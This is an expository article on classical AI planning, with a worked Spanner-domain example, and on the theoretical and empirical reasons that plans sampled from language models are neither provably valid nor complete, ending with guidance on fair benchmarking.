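# Planning with foundation models: why soundness and completeness are missing, and the designs that try to supply them

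## What a sound and complete planner is

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that finds sequences of actions to turn a given situation into a desired one. Its traditional tool is the classical planner, a program that takes a formal description of a task and searches for a plan. Recently, people have also begun to ask foundation models for plans. These are large models, mostly language or vision-language models, trained on broad data. They sample their output from learned probabilities. Anyone can describe a task to such a model in plain English and quickly get a sensible-looking list of steps. A classical planner needs much more preparation, but a well-designed one has two properties that a foundation model lacks. It is sound, meaning every plan it returns is valid, and complete, meaning it finds a plan whenever one exists, given enough time and memory.

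A lot hangs on the word "valid" there, and planning researchers have an exact definition of it.

### States, actions and plans

Classical planning simplifies the world by assuming that the planner fully knows the starting situation, that nothing changes except through its own actions, that each action has one predictable result, and that actions happen one at a time. A *state* is a set of facts, such as "bob is at the shed", and any fact missing from the set counts as false. An *action* has *preconditions*, the facts that must hold before it can be taken, and *effects*, the facts it adds to the state or deletes from it. The *goal* is a set of facts that must hold at the end. The objects, the initial state, the actions and the goal together make up the task model.

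Most planning notations descend from STRIPS, the language of a planner that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson built at the Stanford Research Institute in 1971. Write pre(a) for the preconditions of an action a, add(a) for the facts it adds and del(a) for the facts it deletes. The action is applicable in a state s if s contains everything in pre(a), and taking it gives the new state

s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

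Applying an action removes the facts it deletes from the state, then inserts the facts it adds. A valid plan is a sequence of actions, each applicable when it is taken, that ends in a state satisfying the goal. A plan is merely executable if each action is applicable when it is taken but the sequence may not reach the goal.

Nobody wants to write out these sets for every combination of objects, so planners read PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A domain file describes the kinds of action once, with variables, and a problem file lists the objects, initial state and goal of one instance. Here is an action for tightening a nut, adapted from the listing in *ActionReasoningBench* (2024), a benchmark for reasoning about actions:

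```
(:action tighten_nut
  :parameters (?place - location ?tool - spanner
               ?who - man ?n - nut)
  :precondition (and (at ?who ?place) (at ?n ?place)
                     (carrying ?who ?tool)
                     (useable ?tool) (loose ?n))
  :effect (and (tightened ?n)
               (not (loose ?n)) (not (useable ?tool))))
```

The names with question marks are placeholders that the planner fills with objects of the right type. With four locations, two spanners, one man and two nuts, this schema yields 16 concrete actions. The last effect, `(not (useable ?tool))`, is important because it makes a spanner unusable after it tightens one nut.

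### A man, two spanners and two nuts

The action belongs to Spanner, a domain from the International Planning Competition, the field's recurring contest. Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, give a small instance of it. A man named bob stands in a shed. A one-way path leads from the shed through location1 and location2 to a gate. One spanner lies at each of the two locations (spanner2 at location1 and spanner1 at location2, so the numbers run backwards), and two loose nuts wait at the gate. The goal is to have both nuts tight. Seven actions do it:

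```
1  (walk shed location1 bob)
2  (pickup_spanner location1 spanner2 bob)
3  (walk location1 location2 bob)
4  (pickup_spanner location2 spanner1 bob)
5  (walk location2 gate bob)
6  (tighten_nut gate spanner2 bob nut1)
7  (tighten_nut gate spanner1 bob nut2)
```

After action 5, bob is at the gate carrying both spanners. Action 6 uses up spanner2 and action 7 uses up spanner1. The final state contains both goal facts, so the plan is valid.

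Now suppose bob doesn't bother with the spanner at location2:

```
1  (walk shed location1 bob)
2  (pickup_spanner location1 spanner2 bob)
3  (walk location1 location2 bob)
4  (walk location2 gate bob)
5  (tighten_nut gate spanner2 bob nut1)
6  (tighten_nut gate spanner2 bob nut2)
```

This plan is invalid, although it reads well and is one action shorter. Action 6 needs `(useable spanner2)`, which action 5 has just deleted. The first five actions are executable but leave one nut loose. The mistake comes earlier, at action 4, when bob walks away from the last fresh spanner and has no path back. Drexler, Seipp and Geffner (2022) point out in *Learning Sketches for Decomposing Planning Problems into Subproblems of Bounded Width* that in this domain, no plan exists once the man has left too many spanners behind.

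The task becomes unsolvable if there is a third loose nut at the gate and the goal requires tightening it. There are only two spanners, each works once, and no action makes a spanner usable again. The only correct answer is "no plan", even if a list of actions looks convincing.

### Why breadth-first search is sound and complete

The simplest sound and complete planner is breadth-first search. It needs a successor function, which lists the states reachable from a given state by one applicable action, and a goal test, which decides whether a state satisfies the goal. The search starts with the initial state in a queue. It takes the first state out of the queue, generates its successors, discards any it has already seen, and puts the rest at the back of the queue along with the actions that led to them. If a state passes the goal test, the search returns its list of actions. If the queue becomes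 empty, the search returns "no plan".

On the Spanner task, it first finds that bob can only walk to location1. From there, bob can pick up the spanner or walk on, which makes two new states, and so on. The table counts the new states at each distance from the start, for the original task and for the variant with the third nut.

| Actions from the start | New states, two nuts | New states, three nuts |
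|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 7 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 7 | 1 | 3 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 26 |

With two nuts, the only state at distance seven is the goal. Nine of the other 19 states are dead ends because bob has left a needed spanner behind. With three nuts, the search goes through all 26 states, finds no goal and returns "no plan".

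Soundness is easier to show than completeness. A valid plan is an executable sequence of actions that ends in a goal state. The search extends a sequence only with applicable actions, so every sequence it stores is executable. It returns a sequence only after the last state has passed the goal test, so every plan it returns is valid.

For completeness, suppose that a valid plan exists. Its initial state starts in the queue. Whenever the search takes one of the plan's states out of the queue, it generates the next one, unless it has already met that state. The search must therefore eventually reach a goal state, though perhaps a different one by a different route. It can't go on forever, because there are finitely many states and each enters the queue at most once.

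The "no plan" answer follows from the same argument. If a plan existed, the search would have found one before the queue ran empty. So on the three-nut task, "no plan" is a proven fact about the task model, which is stronger than merely failing to find a plan.

### The limits of the guarantee

Soundness and completeness are guarantees about the task model. If the real spanner1 has rusted solid, the seven-action plan is still valid in the model but will fail at the gate. The proof also concerns the algorithm, and the software that implements it can have bugs. In *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning*, Abdulaziz and Kurz built a planner whose encoding of the task they had proved correct, and used it to test a leading planner of the same type, which sometimes wrongly reported that no plan of a certain length existed.

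The phrase "given enough time and memory" matters because a task can have a very large number of states. The two-nut Spanner task has 28 facts that can be true or false (leaving out the fixed links of the path), so it has 2²⁸, or about 268 million, conceivable states. Only 20 of these are reachable, but few tasks have so few reachable states, and each additional fact can double the number of states. Helmert (2009) observes in *AI Planning* that planning takes time polynomial in the size of the state space (no more than some fixed power of it), but the state space can be exponentially larger than the task description the planner receives.

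Better algorithms help a lot in practice, but it seems that none can be fast on every task. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether a STRIPS task has a plan is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the length of the input, no matter how long it takes. A problem in PSPACE is complete if every other problem in the class can be quickly translated into it, which makes it at least as hard as any of them. A polynomial-time algorithm for planning would therefore give one for every problem in PSPACE, and hardly any complexity theorist expects such an algorithm to exist.

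The proof has two halves. Bylander shows that a modest amount of memory is enough to check whether some plan of at most N actions leads from one state to another. The program tries every possible state as a halfway point, then repeats the check on each half with N cut in two. It stores only one chain of about log₂ N halfway points at a time, although it may run for a very long time. Helmert and Röger (2025), in *Planning and Optimization*, show that planning is as hard as any other problem in the class by turning an arbitrary computer with limited memory into a planning task. Facts record what is in the memory, each action is one step of the machine, and the goal is for the machine to accept its input. A fast planner could therefore quickly determine the outcome of any such computation.

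Bylander's result holds even if no action has more than two preconditions and two effects. When the input consists of schemas with variables, as in PDDL, the problem usually becomes exponentially harder, according to Helmert and Röger. With numerical quantities such as fuel, most versions of the problem are undecidable, so no program can answer correctly on every task. But these results concern the worst case over all possible tasks. Spanner is easy, since bob can pick up every spanner on the way and use each of them once.

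Even writing down a plan can take too long. A plan never needs to visit a state twice, so with n facts it needs at most 2ⁿ − 1 actions, but some tasks need exponentially many. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle with d discs takes 2ᵈ − 1 moves, so 40 discs take more than a trillion.

Checking a plan takes less computation than finding one. The checker goes through the plan once, testing each action's preconditions and updating the state, then tests the goal at the end. The work grows in proportion to the plan's length, and the checker never has to consider actions outside the plan. This is why it can make sense to use a reliable checker on plans from an unreliable source.

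### Sound, complete, optimal

A planner can be sound without being complete, or the reverse, though people often confuse the two properties. A program that gives up on every task is sound because it never returns an invalid plan, but it's useless. A program that solves every solvable task and invents a plan for each unsolvable one is complete but unsound. On the three-nut task, for example, its plan might well have bob tighten the last nut with a worn-out spanner.

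Optimality is a separate property: an optimal planner returns a plan of the lowest possible cost. Breadth-first search is optimal when every action costs the same, because it tries everything reachable within six actions before it tries a seventh. Many sound and complete planners aren't optimal and aren't designed to be. Deciding whether any plan exists and deciding whether one exists within a given cost are both PSPACE-complete in general, but in particular domains the second can be much harder. To rearrange towers of blocks, one can always put every block on the table and build the new towers from the bottom up. Finding the shortest rearrangement is NP-hard, a result Bylander cites, so no fast method is known for it.

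### Validators, and certificates for "no plan"

A validator is a program that checks plans, and the standard one is VAL. It grew out of the third International Planning Competition, where the organisers had several thousand plans to check (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004). VAL simulates the plan step by step in the task model. If a precondition fails, it can print which facts would have to be different. For the plan that reuses spanner2, `(useable spanner2)` would have to be true before the last action. VAL doesn't print how to make it true, and no action in Spanner could.

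Validators are programs, so they need checking too. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, found that VAL could accept invalid plans. For example, it could confuse the fact `(P O AOB)` with `(P OA OB)`, which differs only in spacing. It also crashed on 111 competition tasks. Abdulaziz and Lammich wrote their own validator in Isabelle/HOL, a system in which a computer checks mathematical proofs, and proved that it accepts a plan exactly when the problem is well formed and the plan is valid. It runs about as fast as VAL. Users still have to trust the parser that reads the PDDL files, which the proof doesn't cover, and agree that the proof uses the right definition of "valid plan". That definition takes 50 lines, compared with 224 for the corresponding code in VAL, so reading it is feasible.

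A plan is its own evidence, whereas a bare "no plan" comes with nothing to check. The first planning competition for unsolvable tasks, in 2016, had a rule that a false "unsolvable" would disqualify a planner from the domain in question, to discourage guessing. Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2017), in *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning*, proposed that planners should supply evidence in the form of a set of states with three properties:

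- The initial state is in the set.
- No goal state is in the set.
- No action leads out of the set.

If such a set exists, every executable plan starts and stays inside it, so none reaches the goal. Conversely, every unsolvable task has such a set, namely the set of states reachable from the start. For the three-nut task, the 26 states that breadth-first search visits are a certificate of unsolvability.

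A proof that no plan exists can be much shorter than a list of the reachable states. Take the set of all states with more untightened nuts than useable spanners. The initial state is in this set because it has three untightened nuts and two useable spanners. No goal state is in it, because a goal state has no untightened nuts. Walking and picking things up change neither number, and tightening uses up one spanner and tightens at most one nut, so no action leads out of the set. The same argument works for 300 nuts and 299 spanners, where there are far too many reachable states to list.

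Not every unsolvable task has such a tidy description, and certificates can get very large. In *Inductive Certificates of Unsolvability for Domain-Independent Planning*, Eriksson, Röger and Helmert added certificates to Fast Downward, a widely used planner, and gave it 30 minutes and 2 GiB of memory per task. In one configuration, it found 212 tasks unsolvable without writing certificates. It produced certificates for 136 of them, and a separate verifier with a four-hour limit confirmed 123. In another configuration, it found 223 tasks unsolvable and produced certificates for 191, of which the verifier confirmed 155. Every certificate the verifier finished checking was correct, so the practical obstacles are time and memory. *Formally Verified Validator for Unsolvability Certificates for Automated Planning* presents a validator written and proved correct in the proof language Lean, and *Formally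 Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) covers tasks whose actions have durations.

Optimality needs separate evidence because a valid plan doesn't rule out a lower-cost one. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025) uses nearly the same three properties, with the cost so far attached to each state. The second property becomes that no goal state in the set has a cost below the bound. For the two-nut task the bound is seven, because bob has to make three walks, pick up two spanners and tighten two nuts.

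### How a foundation model produces a plan

A foundation model instead takes a request for a Spanner plan as text and generates the plan as text, a few characters at a time. The software around the model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws a token that marks the end. Reasoning models, which are language models trained further to write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, use the same loop to write the chain.

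Suppose the model's plan already has bob tightening nut1 with spanner2, and the model has written `(tighten_nut gate spanner` for the other nut. The plan can still be valid if the next token is "1", but not if it is "2", because spanner2 is spent. A good model may give "1" a probability of 99.9%, and training may well have taught it to keep track of which spanner is spent. But the loop itself has no successor function or goal test, and nothing in it rules out "2".

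One can measure how often a system's plans are valid. The usual measure is coverage, the number or share of test tasks for which the system found a valid plan. If a model solves 1,000 test tasks out of 1,000, its failure rate on tasks drawn in the same way could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence. The result gives no such bound for tasks drawn in some other way, such as tasks with 50 nuts instead of five. The breadth-first argument covers all of these tasks without any testing.

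A sound and complete planner doesn't necessarily solve more tasks than a model. Breadth-first search would run out of memory on many tasks that a good model gets right, and much better classical planners also leave some benchmark tasks unsolved. The difference is in how they fail. A sound planner that runs out of time returns no plan, so the user knows the task is unsolved, whereas a model can return a neat six-line plan that is invalid because bob uses spanner2 twice.

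## Why a model that generates plans by sampling gives neither guarantee

The invalid six-line plan reached the user because nothing checked it first. It is less obvious whether a good enough model would need a check. Researchers have studied this question using probability, complexity theory and learning theory. Some of their results hold for every model that samples, while others hold only for simplified models that nobody would use.

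### Training for likely text, then for successful text

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. The first, pretraining, adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the model gives high probability to the text in a huge corpus. Pretraining doesn't test whether plans are valid, so an invalid Spanner plan that closely resembles plans in the corpus can get a higher probability than a valid one that looks unusual.

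In post-training, developers often use reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more probable if they earn a high reward. If the reward comes from a validator, training favours valid plans. But when a user later asks for a plan, the validator does not check it. The validator affects that plan only through the model's weights, which made valid plans common on the training tasks.

Strictly speaking, plain sampling can't be sound, because a model normally gives every token a probability above zero. As *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) points out, a model that gives every string a positive probability must sometimes generate false ones. This proof isn't very worrying in practice. If the spent spanner has a probability of one in a trillion trillion, nobody will ever see it in a plan. Software often discards the least likely tokens before sampling, which can remove the spent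 spanner altogether. But because it discards tokens for being improbable, it can also remove the only token that would keep the plan valid.

Some users set the temperature to zero. Temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens, and at zero it always picks the most likely one, which is called greedy decoding. The same request then gives the same plan, unless small rounding differences occasionally change the result. Suppose the model gives the spent spanner a probability of 60% and the fresh one 40%. Ordinary sampling would give a valid plan four times in ten, while temperature zero would give the same invalid plan every time.

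### How errors add up over a long plan

If each step of a plan is right with probability p, independently of the other steps, then the probability that all n steps are right is pⁿ.

| Step accuracy | 7 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 93% | 61% | 13% | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 99.3% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 0.9999 | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

For 200-step plans to be valid 99% of the time, the model could afford only about one wrong step in 20,000.

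Figures like these assume that errors are independent, and real errors aren't, so step accuracy alone doesn't determine how many plans are valid. Suppose two models both get 99% of steps right. One errs at random, so 13% of its 200-step plans are valid. The other misunderstands one task in a hundred and gets every step of it wrong, but makes no mistakes on the rest, so 99% of its plans are valid, however long they are.

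A reasoning model may also correct itself before it answers, for example by changing a draft plan after noticing that bob has used a spanner twice. If a mistake remains in the final plan, whether later actions can repair it depends on the mistake. A block on the wrong tower can usually be put back on the table with a few extra actions, but bob can't go back for a spanner because the path is one-way. And if an action's preconditions don't hold, the plan is invalid whatever actions follow.

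Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026), in *Planning with Transformers*, use a bound that allows for recovery, which they take from earlier work by Dziri and colleagues. A correct procedure updates the state at each step, and the model applies an imperfect copy of it. Let ε be the probability that the copy errs at a step that starts from the right state. Let c be an upper limit on the probability that a wrong state becomes right again at the next step. If p(t) is the probability that the state is wrong after t steps, then

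p(t) ≥ ε · (1 − p(t−1)) + (1 − c) · p(t−1)

The first term covers runs that were right until now and go wrong, the second runs that were wrong and stay wrong. As long as c + ε is below 1, the probability of failure on very long runs is at least

ε / (c + ε)

which is the level where new errors and recoveries balance. With an error rate of 1% per step and no recovery, long runs are certain to fail. If c is 0.1%, at least 91% of them fail, and if c is 10%, the bound is only 9%. So this theorem predicts near-certain failure only when recovery is much rarer than error.

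Futuhi and Sturtevant then let ε grow. Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that collect information from earlier tokens by a mechanism called attention. It computes a score for each token, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes a weighted average. If the text keeps growing and most of the new tokens are irrelevant to the current step, they take up more and more of the total weight. In a simplified transformer, Futuhi and Sturtevant prove, the error rate per step then climbs towards 1 − 1/V, where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. That is the error rate of a blind guess. The bound on failure becomes

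1 − c / (c + 1 − 1/V)

The theorem still requires c plus the error rate to stay below 1 at every step, so c can be at most 1/V. The eventual probability of failure is therefore at least 1 − 1/V, or 99.7% for the 300-token vocabularies in the experiments.

But "eventual" can mean a very long time, as their formula for a choice between the right token and a single rival shows. Suppose the error rate starts at 1%, each step needs 100 relevant tokens, and each step adds 50 irrelevant ones. After 200 steps, the error rate is 5% if a relevant token gets ten times the weight of an irrelevant one, but only 1.03% if it gets a hundred times the weight.

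The proof also assumes a single layer of attention, two levels of score, normally distributed contributions from the tokens, greedy decoding and text that is never shortened. Real models have many layers and may learn to pick out the relevant text. It is also debatable how much of a plan is irrelevant, since the earlier actions determine the current state. A model that regularly writes out the state can ignore most of what came before. Futuhi and Sturtevant's own system, Chain of Computation, keeps ε constant by supplying only the relevant text at each step.

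### What a transformer can compute

Even with ideal weights, a transformer may be unable to do the computation a task needs. It passes its input through a fixed number of layers, whether the task has two nuts or two thousand, and each layer handles all the tokens in parallel. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the consequences.

A transformer that answers immediately, without writing any reasoning, can solve only problems in the class TC⁰ if the precision of its numbers grows with the logarithm of the input length. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many gates, where each gate computes AND, OR, NOT or whether more than half of its inputs are true. Researchers prove this limit by replacing each part of a transformer layer with a small circuit and joining the circuits together, so a fixed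 number of transformer layers gives a fixed number of circuit layers.

TC⁰ includes addition and counting, but probably not following five cups through a long series of swaps. Following the cups resembles what a planner does when it keeps track of a state. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) use the cup problem as one of their tests in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*.

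Written reasoning helps because the network runs again for each new token, taking the earlier tokens as input. A transformer can use the tokens to simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. The tokens record the machine's moves and the symbols it writes. To find the symbol at the current position, the transformer adds up the moves to compute that position, finds the machine's last visit there, and retrieves the symbol written then.

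The table sets these results beside Bylander's theorem that deciding whether a STRIPS task has a plan is PSPACE-complete.

| Written reasoning | What a transformer can solve | Deciding plan existence for every STRIPS task |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | Impossible |
| Polynomially many tokens | Exactly the problems that take polynomial time | Impossible unless P = PSPACE |
| Unlimited | Anything a Turing machine can | Possible, perhaps with exponentially many tokens |

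The "impossible" in the first row doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture, because every problem in TC⁰ can be solved with logarithmic memory, and a classic theorem shows that polynomial memory solves strictly more problems. The second row depends on the belief that some problems in PSPACE take more than polynomial time. It also applies to a variant of attention that averages over only the highest-scoring tokens, whereas the third row's proof covers the attention that real models use.

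The model in the third row needs a context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) that grows with the memory the computation requires. *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (2025) discusses an earlier construction that keeps the window as short as possible but is very slow, because it takes more reasoning tokens per machine step as the memory grows. For planning, the length of the reasoning is the bigger concern, because a transformer that followed Bylander's halving method would need little memory but might have to write out exponentially many steps.

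The theorems rule out a transformer that decides plan existence correctly for every STRIPS task and always answers at once. They do not show that transformers are worse at planning than other programs. Classical planners face the same worst case, which does not arise in easy domains such as Spanner. The complexity classes also describe behavior as inputs grow without limit, while a real model has a fixed context window of, for example, 256,000 tokens.

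### What it can learn from short plans

Training may never find ideal weights, even if they exist. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (Sarrof, Du and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for plan verification, which is easier than planning. The transformer gets an initial state, a plan and a goal, and has to output whether the plan is valid. The researchers studied whether a transformer trained on short plans can learn to verify long ones. If it can't, no finite set of training examples will teach it to verify plans of every length.

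It depends on how actions change facts. In the Colors domain, actions add a colour to a bag or remove it. In the strict version, an action can add red only if the bag has no red, and remove it only if the bag has some. Adding and removing red must then alternate, so counting these actions is enough to tell whether the bag contains red. If the bag started empty, it now contains red exactly when there has been one more "add" than "remove". Attention averages over the whole text, which makes this kind of counting easy.

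In the loose version, adding red to a bag that already has red is allowed and does nothing. Compare these two plans for a bag that starts empty:

```
add red, add red, remove red      (no red in the bag)
add red, remove red, add red      (red in the bag)
```

The counts are the same, but the results differ. To get the answer, the transformer has to find the last action that affected the fact, however many irrelevant actions come after it. Transformers trained on short texts tend to get this wrong on longer ones.

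Sarrof and colleagues call a domain well-formed if every effect of an action changes something each time the action is applied. Spanner is well-formed. A spanner starts out useable, and bob can tighten a nut with it only if it is still useable, so counting the times he has used it shows its condition. In a delete-free domain, actions only add facts, so a fact holds if it was true at the start or an action has added it. For both classes, Sarrof and colleagues proved that transformers can learn to verify plans longer than those in training, even if the longer plans involve more objects. They also proved that this fails in some STRIPS domains. It also fails in some domains with conditional effects, where what an action does depends on the state.

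The proofs assume an idealised learner that searches a restricted family of transformers and selects the simplest one that is correct on every input up to half the target length. If a suitable counting program exists for the task, then for all sufficiently large target lengths, the selected transformer is correct on inputs up to the full length. Actual training uses a sample of inputs and adjusts the weights in many small steps, which isn't guaranteed to find the simplest solution.

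The experiments still agreed well with the theory. Sarrof and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on plans of 11 to 100 actions and tested them on plans of up to 200. Half of the plans were valid, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. In Colors with 15 objects and 181 to 200 actions, accuracy was 99.3% in the strict version and 63.5% in the loose one. In a delete-free domain where a robot moves balls between rooms, accuracy was 90.1% on the longest plans, and 98.1% in the well-formed version.

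Their third domain was the puzzle Lights Out, where pressing a light on a 5×5 grid switches it and its neighbours on or off. When Sarrof and colleagues described the puzzle with conditional effects, the transformers performed at chance, even on plans as short as those in training. They then rewrote the puzzle as a well-formed domain with 512 kinds of action, one for each possible setting of a light and its neighbours before a press. On this version the transformers were almost perfect.

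Seven of the ten domains in the learning track of the 2023 planning competition are well-formed, so the positive result covers a good part of what planning researchers test. But it doesn't make a trained transformer a sound verifier. The theory describes an idealised learner that eventually makes no mistakes, and the trained transformer was still wrong on 0.7% of the longest plans in the strict version of Colors. The theory also doesn't cover how most current models encode token positions, and it concerns checking plans rather than finding them.

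It also leaves out written reasoning, which Kraus and colleagues added in their follow-up. Written reasoning lets a transformer compute anything in principle, but they found that what it is guaranteed to learn depends on its vocabulary. If the vocabulary is fixed, a transformer is guaranteed to continue its reasoning correctly beyond the training length only on problems that were already in TC⁰. If the vocabulary grows with the problem, so that each memory cell has its own "signpost" token, the same idealised learning can teach a transformer to simulate any Turing machine.

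The reasoning must also record each change with its old and new value, as in "1 → 0", which restores the conditions of a well-formed domain and makes counting work again. In one experiment, small transformers trained to determine whether a string has an even number of ones failed on strings longer than those in training when they learned from ordinary reasoning, but succeeded at twice the training length when they learned from records of changes. Comments that record changes also helped three existing language models, including Llama 3.3 70B, work out the final values of variables in a program.

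### Errors in generating and errors in telling plans apart

A different kind of theorem links the errors a model generates to its ability to tell valid text from invalid text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, mainly to explain false statements, but it applies to any text that is either valid or invalid.

Take a set of plausible strings, some valid and some errors, and suppose that the training data contain only valid ones. Now make a quiz. Half of its items are valid strings, drawn as often as they occur in the training data, and half are errors, drawn uniformly at random. To take the quiz, the model labels a string "valid" if it gives that string a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors in the set. Write err_quiz for the share of items it labels wrongly, and err for the probability that it generates an error when it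 writes freely. Then

err ≥ 2 · err_quiz − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid strings. The last term, δ, measures calibration. It is the difference between the probability that the model gives to all the strings above the threshold and the probability that they have in the training data.

To prove the bound, suppose a fraction f of the errors lie above the threshold. Each has a probability of more than 1/|E|, so the model generates one of them with a probability of at least f. Suppose also that valid strings making up a fraction g of the training data lie below the threshold. The model must then give strings below the threshold a total probability of at least g − δ. The valid strings among them have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, so the errors among them have at least g − δ − |V|/|E|. Adding this to f gives the bound, since f + g is twice the quiz error.

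The two-nut Spanner task has four valid plans of seven actions, because bob can start with either spanner and either nut. One can write 40 different actions with the task's objects, including absurd ones such as walking from the gate to the gate, so 1,080 sequences differ from a valid plan in exactly one action. If a model trained on the four valid plans mislabels 1% of the quiz made from these sequences, it must generate an invalid plan with probability at least 1.6% minus δ.

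The result depends heavily on which errors go into the set. If the set contains all 164 billion sequences of seven actions, nearly all the errors are nonsense, so they are easy to label correctly and the lower bound is close to zero. For a model that never mislabels a sequence, the result gives no lower bound.

The bound is strongest for arbitrary facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, where no pattern helps. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least about 20% of them wrong. *Innovation* (2026) restates an earlier version of this result. In that version, a calibrated model's error rate is roughly the total probability of the facts missing from its training data, assuming that most plausible statements are false and that all the unseen ones are equally likely to be true. Whether a plan is valid follows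 from the rules of the domain, so it isn't arbitrary in this way. But a user who asks for a plan without fully describing the situation leaves the model to fill in facts that may well be arbitrary, such as which shed has a spare spanner.

The theorem also has little bearing on models after post-training, as Kalai and colleagues make clear. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because otherwise the model could fit its training data better just by rescaling its probabilities. Reinforcement learning can undo this, and GPT-4's measured calibration was worse afterwards than before. Kalai and colleagues also describe a system that never errs because it answers only from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know". This system is sound but of limited use, like the planner that gives up on every task.

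"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that errors persist after post-training largely because most tests give one point for a right answer and none for anything else. A guess never scores worse than "I don't know" on such tests and sometimes scores better. Coverage has the same problem, since an invalid plan and an honest refusal both count as zero. The paper proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for mistakes. With a threshold of 90%, an invalid plan would lose nine points.

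### Why giving up proves nothing

Breadth-first search returns "no plan" only after it has checked every reachable state. A model stops generating when the software samples the end token or the output reaches a length limit, and neither condition depends on whether every reachable state has been checked. The model can therefore output "no plan exists" for a task that has a plan.

On the Spanner task with three nuts, a good model may well output the explanation that the task is unsolvable because there are only two spanners and each works once. This argument is correct and anyone can check it, so it gives the user good reason to believe the conclusion, regardless of who or what produced it. If the output is only "unsolvable", with no argument, the user has only the model's track record to go on.

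Sampling more plans doesn't help much either. If a model fails on the same task 1,000 times in a row, its chance of success per attempt is probably below 0.3%, but the task may still have a plan that the model hardly ever generates.

Endless sampling gives a weak form of completeness. If every string has a positive probability, repeated sampling will eventually produce a valid plan, provided one exists and fits in the window, and a validator can recognise it. But the same is true of a program that picks actions at random. On the two-nut task, such a program would need about 41 billion attempts on average to produce one of the four shortest plans, and it would never return "no plan". At temperature zero, the model loses even this weak guarantee because every attempt is the same.

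Learning theory has a rough counterpart to the tension between soundness and completeness. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) finds that, for a broad range of formal languages, a program that learns from examples of valid strings and goes beyond them either generates some invalid strings or misses part of the valid range. In planning, a task model specifies the rules, so nobody has to infer them from examples. The trade-off therefore applies to a model that learned to plan from sample plans, but not to breadth-first search.

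### What the theorems leave open

A trained model could still return a valid plan for every Spanner task. The domain is well-formed, the strategy is simple, a transformer can easily do the necessary computation, and none of the results above rules it out. With greedy decoding, the model and its software amount to a fixed function from tasks to plans, so whether it always returns a valid plan has a definite answer.

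If the set of tasks is limited, a model can be tested on all of them. Futuhi and Sturtevant ran their small blocks-world model on all 40,320 orders in which eight blocks can start in a stack, and it solved every task. For those tasks, under the same conditions, this result is as good as a proof. It doesn't cover nine blocks, and with more blocks the number of tasks soon becomes too large to test them all.

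A proof for every size of task would need a general argument, like the one for breadth-first search, which was short because the algorithm is short. A foundation model has billions of weights, and nobody knows how to prove from them that the spent spanner will never be the most likely token, for any number of nuts and any wording of the request. No one has such a proof for any foundation model that people use for planning, and a new version with new weights would need a new proof.

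## Measuring how often unaided models produce valid plans

Without a proof, testing is the only way to find out how reliably a model plans. In the basic test, an unaided model gets a task as text and has to return a plan, with no validator, planner or other tool. Published success rates range from zero to 100%. Most of that variation comes from the choice of models and tasks, so a success rate means little without the details of the test.

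### How to run a fair test

Planning researchers have held competitions between planners since 1998. Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026) drew on that experience in *Position* to write guidelines for testing language models.

The tester first defines the states, the actions, the goal and what counts as a solution. In *satisficing* planning, unlike optimal planning, any valid plan will do. Katz and colleagues discuss the objection that strict validity is the wrong standard because real requests are often vague, with shifting goals and missing facts. They reply that the tester should then pick a well-defined version of the task, because otherwise nobody can check the answers. A clear definition also helps keep other abilities, such as using tools or looking up facts, out of the score. If they are mixed in, the tester can't tell which ability failed.

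The tasks should be new. Solutions to public benchmarks are online, so a model may have seen them in training, and a high score may reflect memory. Free generators exist for more than 60 PDDL domains. But a generator can produce the same task twice under different object names, so a random split of its output can put the same task in both the training and test sets. The test tasks should also be larger than the training tasks or need longer plans. Katz and colleagues describe how larger tasks can still be much easier than they look in Blocksworld, the domain of rearranging towers of blocks. Suppose the test tasks have up to 20 blocks, but the tester keeps only those with plans of at most ten actions. Moving a block takes two actions, so these plans move at most five blocks.

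A sound validator such as VAL has to check every plan. Some researchers use another language model as the judge, which Katz and colleagues consider unreliable for planning. Others write their own checking code for each task, which has sometimes accepted actions that the rules don't allow. Errors can also enter before a plan is generated. In an early version of the benchmark AutoPlanBench, a language model translating PDDL into English turned `get-pop`, an action for getting a soda, into "get population of an object".

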